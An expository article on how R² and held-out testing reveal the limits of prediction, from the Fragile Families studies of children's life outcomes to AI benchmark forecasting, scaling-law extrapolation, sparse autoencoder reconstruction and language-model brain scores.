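A lookup table is useless for predicting people's lives from thousands of facts about them, because no two people share all the same facts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which Salganik and colleagues instead asked many researchers to attempt the same predictions. The challenge used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents.

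The data contained 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. Teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. Salganik and colleagues scored 160 teams on 1,591 families whose outcomes no team had seen.

The best held-out R² was about 0.2 for material hardship, such as trouble paying bills, and 0.19 for the child's average school grade. It was about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes: the child's grit, eviction, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. An R² of 0.19 reduces the typical error by 10%.

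Salganik and colleagues also fitted a regression with four predictors chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome at age 9, or a closely related measure. The best submissions were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The low scores are therefore unlikely to be the result of one team's poor choice of method. A higher R² might still have been possible, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, and that may have been too little data.

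Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose child's grades were far from the winning model's prediction. Grades ran from 1 to 4. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. This happened years after the last predictors were recorded. A girl predicted to average 3.04 got 3.75, helped by a neighbour and grandparents whose support the survey had not covered. Another girl, predicted to average 2.71, got 1.25. She had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the interviewers learned of fights and calls to the police.

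These cases show how later events, missing predictors and crude measurement can each spoil a prediction, but not how much of the variance each accounts for. It is also easy to find a plausible explanation once a child's grades are known. The interviewers tried to limit this problem by having someone who did not know the grades lead each conversation. They found no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

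### Predicting 484 outcomes

Six outcomes are too few to show whether life outcomes in general are hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including health, money, schooling and relationships. They started with over 15,000 predictors and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, varying the method, its settings and the number of predictors (from 1 to 50).

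With so many models, the one with the best test score was probably partly lucky. Cantrell and colleagues avoided this problem with nested cross-validation. They divided 2,121 families into five folds and set one aside. They split the other four into five inner folds, which they used to choose the best procedure. They then tested that procedure on the fold they had set aside, and repeated the process with each of the other folds set aside in turn. They pooled the squared errors and used the training mean as the baseline, which avoids the problems that Simmons found with small folds.

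They give three reasons for choosing R². It comes from the MSE, which has a strong theoretical basis. It has no units, so they could compare outcomes as different as income and a yes-or-no diagnosis. Its scale is also easy to interpret. But the comparison has a weakness, because the highest R² that could be reached differs between outcomes. An R² of 0.03 could be close to the maximum for a rare event and far below it for a stable trait.

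The median R² was 0.03, which means the typical error fell by about 1.5%. R² was zero or negative for 31% of the outcomes. For the five outcomes also used in the Challenge, the results were similar to those of the winning teams.

To see how much the complex procedure added, Cantrell and colleagues compared it with a regression that used only the predictor most strongly related to the outcome in the training data. The table shows some of the most predictable outcomes.

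| Outcome at age 15 | R², chosen procedure | R², one predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Child diagnosed with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The median gain over one predictor was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06. The single predictor did better for 31% of outcomes. This happened even though it was among the candidates, because the procedure that did best in the inner folds sometimes did worse on new families.

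Height seemed to be an exception, with a gain of 0.29, but the benchmark model there used only the child's sex as a predictor. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height relative to others at age 9, the two-predictor model also reached an R² of 0.62. The gain was large because the benchmark was weak, not because there was a complicated pattern that only machine learning could find.

Some kinds of outcome were easier to predict than others. The median R² was 0.49 for measures of height and weight, 0.11 for outcomes about parents alone, and 0.02 for outcomes about the child alone. Scales that combine several questions had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues had expected scales to be more predictable, because errors in separate answers partly cancel out. But the R² values of these groups overlap a great deal, so the kind of outcome is a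 weak guide to how predictable it will be.

### Whether the limits lie in the data or in life

Cantrell and colleagues used all the outcomes the survey asked about at age 15, except those that did not suit their method. They do not treat these outcomes as a random sample of everything that can happen to people. A researcher working on one outcome might prepare its predictors more carefully, and newer models trained in advance on many other tables of data might predict better.

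Other data could also give different results. Government records cover far more people than surveys, but often lack the most useful information. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large population register, mainly because the survey included people's intentions to have children.

The R² that can be reached also depends on the task. Forecasts of a child's life one month ahead would probably be more accurate than forecasts six years ahead. On the other hand, all the families belonged to one generation, and the test outcomes came from the same period as the training outcomes. A model in real use has to predict later periods, when the relationships it learned may have changed.

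The results are therefore good evidence about what common methods can do with a detailed survey of about 2,000 families, so an agency with similar data should doubt that a complex model will predict individual lives well, or much better than a simple one. But the results are weak evidence about how predictable lives are, because a model's population R² is only a lower limit on what its predictors could explain, and researchers could collect other predictors.

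Yan and Rahal go further and argue that nobody can know the ultimate ceiling on R², because nobody knows what data or methods will exist in future. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the ceiling only for a fixed set of predictors, so their work is compatible with this argument. Their method needs many cases with identical values on those predictors. The Fragile Families data lack such cases, so researchers can't estimate even this narrower ceiling without further assumptions.

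Salganik and colleagues suggest three possible answers to what the low scores mean for the more than 750 articles that had used the study by 2020. One is that social scientists understand children's lives less well than they thought. Another is that prediction is the wrong test, since a researcher can describe a gap between groups or estimate the effect of a cause without being able to predict individual outcomes. A third is that existing theories are correct but don't explain why individual lives are so hard to predict.

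A larger sample could show how much of the problem comes from having too few cases. Cantrell and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis on the half of the families they set aside, and then on all 4,242. If R² rises clearly in the full sample, some of the present error must be learning error. If it hardly changes, missing predictors, poor measurement and chance become more likely explanations, though the methods may also be unable to use the extra data.

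## R² in evaluations of AI systems

In the studies of life outcomes, researchers tested the models on families whose data had not been used in training. Training and test data are harder to separate in evaluations of AI systems, because many AI models are closely related and many tests overlap. Researchers use R² or similar measures to assess predictions of benchmark scores, descriptions of growth over time, copies of a model's internal activity, and comparisons between language models and the brain.

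### Predicting benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models. Running one can be expensive, so researchers try to predict scores from results they already have. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) did this with 56,143 results from the BIG-bench benchmark, covering 313 tasks and 51 language models from six families, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. They predicted each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

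The table shows how well a small neural network predicted results that it had not seen, depending on which results they held out.

| Held-out results | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Random individual results | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| Random pairs of family and task | 0.89 | 0.074 |
| Blocks of several families on several tasks | 0.86 | 0.084 |
| Everything from the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 0.131 |
| Everything from the largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 0.271 |

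Individual results held out at random are easy to predict because the training data usually contain near-copies of them. If the training data include a model's scores on a task with one and three worked examples, the network can predict its score with two. Holding out blocks removes these near-copies, but the training data still include each model family's results on other tasks and other families' results on the same task. The last two rows are the only ones in which the network has to predict results for a model that is absent from the training data and larger than any other in its family.

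R² is lower for the largest PaLM model because the typical error is more than five times as large as for random results. The model's scores vary slightly more than the others, which would raise R² if the errors stayed the same. The baseline doesn't explain the difference, since it is always the mean of the test results.

Even the R² of 0.95 is partly due to some tasks being much harder than others and some models being much better than others. A rule that adds one adjustment for the model and one for the task has an R² of 0.71 on random results. The network removes about 83% of the squared error that this rule leaves, which is a fairer measure of what it learned about particular combinations of model and task.

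A developer may also care about only one task. Within a single task, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.82 for random results and 0.62 for the blocks. Both are less impressive than the R² values, because R² also rises when the predictions correctly separate hard tasks from easy ones.

Ye and colleagues also measured how much a small leak of test results raises R². Researchers usually train several versions of a network and keep the one that does best on some extra data. When Ye and colleagues used 10% of the largest PaLM model's results to make this choice, R² on the other 90% rose from 0.15 to 0.57, although the network had not trained on any of that model's results. Adding the 10% to the training data instead gave an R² of 0.68. Nobody has a model's results before it exists, so only the 0.15 describes a real forecast.

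### Predicting newer models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two factors explain more than 90% of the variance between models. The first is general capability, and the second separates kinds of task, such as coding and competition mathematics.

Most models have scores on only some benchmarks, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated these percentages on small subsets of the data with no missing scores. The last column of the table gives the number of factors that would explain 100% of the variance in any data of that size, even random numbers.

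| Benchmarks | Models | One factor | Two factors | Factors needed for 100%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 4 |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 6 |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 5 |

The baseline is each benchmark's average score, and no scores are held out. Two factors would explain a good part of the variance in such small tables by chance, so the percentages alone are weak evidence that two factors are enough. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a separate, more convincing test in which they hid some scores and predicted them. The error was smallest with two factors and rose when they added more.

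Their prediction method has a median error of 4.6 points when it fills in a random half of each model's scores. They also tested it on 27 models using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when they revealed one of each new model's scores, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

The last two figures are too favourable because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 published scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 30 errors lies between the fifth and sixth smallest of the 20 real ones. Revealing more scores probably does help, but the figures exaggerate the benefit.

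These errors are in points, so converting them to R² requires knowing how much each benchmark's scores vary. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found larger errors on benchmarks with widely spread scores, but R² could still be higher on those benchmarks.

Predictions depend heavily on having data from models similar to the target. They became worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed models whose scores closely tracked the target's, or when they trained the method on the oldest third of models instead of the middle third. Removing models from the target's own company had no clear effect. Holding out one company's models is therefore not always enough, because the training data may still include a competitor's model with almost the same pattern of scores.

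Leakage can also come from results a model has memorized. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 predict a model's benchmark scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt named the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it did not. The names may help because they let GPT-5.5 use information about what the benchmarks test, or because they let it recall published results.

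Other researchers have held out whole model families. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier work that found benchmark scores moderately predictable from the computing power used in training. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) predicted scores after excluding each test model's family from the training data. Its errors were slightly larger than those of a simpler formula based on computing power and family. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) estimated full benchmark scores for held-out families from 10% of the questions. The best method had an RMSE of 1.92, compared with 3.34 when questions were chosen at random, so choosing questions carefully still helped with unfamiliar families.

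### Estimating a score from fewer questions

A random choice of questions can be too easy or too hard. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so an easy selection makes most of them look better than they are, and testing more models doesn't average this shared error away. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, give a formula for its typical size. If a developer picks k questions at random from N,

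shared error = √[(N − k) / (k(N − 1))] × standard deviation of difficulty

A question's difficulty here is the average score of all the models on it. If 100 of 1,000 questions are selected and difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.3, the shared error is about 2.8 percentage points.

Ling and colleagues reduce this error by running a few cheap "probe" models on a large pool of questions, drawing many random selections from the pool, and keeping the selection on which the models' average scores are closest to their averages for the whole pool. R² measures how much of the variance in difficulty the probe models' scores explain. The baseline is the average difficulty. The definition uses every question and every model, so no data is held out.

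If the selection exactly matched the probe models' averages on the full benchmark, the shared error would be multiplied by √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.5 would reduce it from 2.8 points to 2.0, and halving it would take an R² of 0.75. This is a theoretical limit, because a real search won't find a perfect match.

Across 70 benchmarks, the average error fell from 3.47 to 2.92 points for text, from 3.24 to 2.87 for tasks that also involve images or other media, and from 6.14 to 5.43 for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. These reductions of 11% to 16% also include errors that the models don't share. A high R² would show that the same questions are hard for the probe models and the other models, but not that the questions measure anything useful.

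### Trend lines over time

Charts of AI progress often plot a measure of ability against models' release dates. The evaluator METR, for example, tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If time horizons double at regular intervals, the points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance.

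A straight line on such a chart can have a very high R² even if growth is speeding up or slowing down. The table shows three invented series of time horizons, in minutes except in the last row.

| Year | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 37 |
| 5 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
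| 6 | 239 | 338 | 169 |
| R² of a straight line, years 0 to 6 | 1 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Year 9, if the pattern continues | 90 hours | 828 hours | 10 hours |

The same straight line fits all three series best, with an R² of at least 0.987 for each. But three years after the data end, the accelerating series is more than 80 times as high as the slowing one.

R² is so high because the baseline is the average of the logarithms, which predicts no growth. Time horizons grow several-hundredfold in every series, so almost any rising curve would be far more accurate than that baseline. The high R² supports the claim that time horizons grew, and roughly how fast, but it is hardly evidence that they grew exponentially. It is also not evidence about the cause, since two unrelated series that both rise can have a high R² too. Some charts also include only models that set a new record, so the plotted time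 horizons can never fall.

A curve that allows for acceleration would have an R² of 1 for all three series, but the extra term would raise R² even if it fitted only noise. The accelerating series departs from the straight line by at most half a doubling. If measurement error typically shifts each time horizon by half a doubling, the curvature would be less than two standard errors from zero, and seven points would not be enough to detect it reliably.

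New data would separate the curves much faster. In year 7, the accelerating curve is 1.2 doublings above the straight line and the slowing curve is 1.2 doublings below it. Researchers can imitate this test by fitting each curve to the early points and predicting the later ones. The comparison should include a simple forecast, such as growth continuing at last year's rate, because a forecast of no growth is too easy to beat.

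### Testing growth curves on larger models

Researchers already run this kind of test when they predict how models improve with scale. *EvoDuet* (2026), a study of automated scientific discovery, includes a task in which a formula must predict errors on nine benchmarks from computing power. The study computes R² on 127 observations at higher computing power than any in the training data, so a formula that fits only the smaller models will not score well.

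Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, compared formulas for a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. The best-known formula, named after the Chinchilla language model, is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants to estimate. According to this formula, a larger N always lowers the loss. In reality, a model that is too large for its data can overfit, so Bryant and Liu added a term for this and an upper limit on the loss.

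Their formula has eight constants instead of five, which gives it an advantage on the data it was fitted to, so they held out roughly the top 10% of training runs by computing power or by data. Their formula had the smallest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. The Chinchilla formula was off by about 2% on the largest runs from the original Chinchilla experiments, but by about 39% for small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, often from repeated data. A formula can therefore extrapolate well in the conditions it was designed for and badly elsewhere.

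How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less computing power to predict how often a target model trained with more would solve benchmark problems. The forecasts were useful if some of these models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power. When all of them had less, the errors grew and the estimated constants became unreliable.

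### Rebuilding a model's internal activity

R² also appears in research on what happens inside AI models. At each step, a language model's internal activity is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a small number of active features, which researchers hope to interpret, and then rebuilds the original numbers from those features. R² measures how much closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals than the average activity, which serves as the baseline, is. The test data should be text that was not used to train the autoencoder.

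A high R² does not guarantee that the features preserve the model's behaviour. Suppose 95% of the variance in the activity reflects the topic of a text and 5% reflects whether a sentence contains "not". An autoencoder that keeps the topic and loses the negation has an R² of 0.95, but a model that used the rebuilt activity could no longer distinguish "safe" from "not safe". An autoencoder can also have a low R² without changing the model's behaviour, if it loses only activity that the rest of the model doesn't use.

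R² gives equal weight to errors of the same size in every direction, but the model's later calculations may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others. To test how these errors affect behaviour, researchers can put the rebuilt activity back into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word.

The result of this test depends on a baseline too. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.2 with the rebuilt activity, and 13.0 with all the activity replaced by zeros. The autoencoder has recovered 98% of the difference in loss between the original model and the zeroed one. But a rise from 3.0 to 3.2 is equivalent to the model choosing the next word from 24.5 equally likely words instead of 20.1, an increase of about 22%. If a much smaller model also has a loss of 3.2, it is a more informative comparison than the zeroed model.

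Average loss can still hide a failure in something the model rarely does, such as refusing a dangerous request. Before using the features to study refusals, researchers should check that the model still refuses the same requests with the rebuilt activity.

### Predicting brain recordings

Neuroscientists also use a language model's internal activity to predict recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening to the same text. The accuracy of the predictions is the model's "brain score". In one influential study of 43 models, GPT2-XL reached the noise ceiling on one of three datasets. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word.

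*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the three datasets, concentrating on two experiments in which people read passages of three or four sentences in a brain scanner. The scanner took one image after each sentence. The baseline was the mean of the training data.

Earlier studies shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training data. Brain signals measured close together in time tend to be similar, whatever the person is reading. Suppose the four brain images from a passage share half of their variance and the rest is independent. The average of three images predicts the fourth with an R² of 0.375, without any information about language. Keeping whole passages together in the test set prevents this.

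Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that encodes only which passage an image came from and how close in time it was to the other images. With shuffled sentences, this predictor had a higher R² than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

Holding out whole passages also changed which of GPT2-XL's layers, the successive stages in which it processes text, seemed most like the brain. The early and late layers scored highest with shuffled sentences, but the middle layers did when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the scores from the two methods had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments. Shuffling therefore exaggerated the match and also reversed the conclusion about which layers matched best.

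Some researchers had been impressed that even untrained language models could predict brain recordings. When whole passages were held out, a sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted the recordings better than any combination of features that included an untrained GPT2-XL. For the trained model, these two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the score. Word senses in context and sentence structure added a little.

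Before averaging R² over small regions of the brain, Feghhi and colleagues replaced every negative value with zero, which makes all the average scores somewhat too high. Even a useless predictor has a positive R² in some regions by chance, so its average would be above zero.

The same leakage occurs outside neuroscience. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of crops, climate and wildlife in which random splits made models look more accurate than they were, because places or dates in the test set were close to ones in the training set. Holding out whole regions or periods gave more realistic results.

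### Later studies of brain scores

A high brain score can hold up under careful testing and still be weak evidence about how the brain works. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If the match came from predicting the next word, the layers' brain scores should have followed a pattern related to how surprising each word was, but they did not. A model and a brain may both respond to the meanings of words without processing sentences in the same way.

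*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much stricter standard, using correlations instead of R². The language model's activity had to predict brain recordings better than simple features of the text and better than deliberately damaged versions of itself, such as activity shifted in time. It also had to reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. The method was capable of giving a positive result, since it detected an artificial signal added as a test and recognised repeated recordings from one of two brain datasets.

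This is weak evidence against studies with high brain scores, because the models in Jia's data barely predicted the recordings. Only 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predictions and recordings. The language model did better than the simple features in 196 comparisons, so in at least 161 of those its predictions did not correlate positively with the recordings.

### Repeated splits and the choice of mean

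Even without leakage, a score depends on which cases happen to be in the test set. Researchers can make it more stable by repeating the random split many times and averaging the results. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) measures the benefit as a "sample gain". A gain of 5 means repeated splits reduce the random variation from limited test data as much as a single test set five times as large.

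Eve and colleagues found that 20 splits gave a gain of 7.5 for ridge regression on simulated data when calculated from R², but only 3.4 when calculated from squared error. Each split's R² used the mean of that split's own test cases as the baseline. When they used the mean of the whole study instead, the R² gain fell to 3.2. Changing the baseline barely affected the gain for the other methods they tested.

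The difference probably arises because this ridge model shrinks its predictions so strongly that its squared error rises and falls with the spread of the test outcomes. Dividing by that spread cancels most of the variation in R². Much of the remaining variation comes from the choice of baseline, because the test sets' means differ by chance, and it averages out over 20 splits.

For this reason, Eve and colleagues report their main results using squared error. With 250 test cases in each split, a gain of 7.5 would suggest that 20 splits are equivalent to a single test set of 1,875 cases. The gains of 3.2 and 3.4 suggest that they are equivalent to one of 800 to 850 cases.
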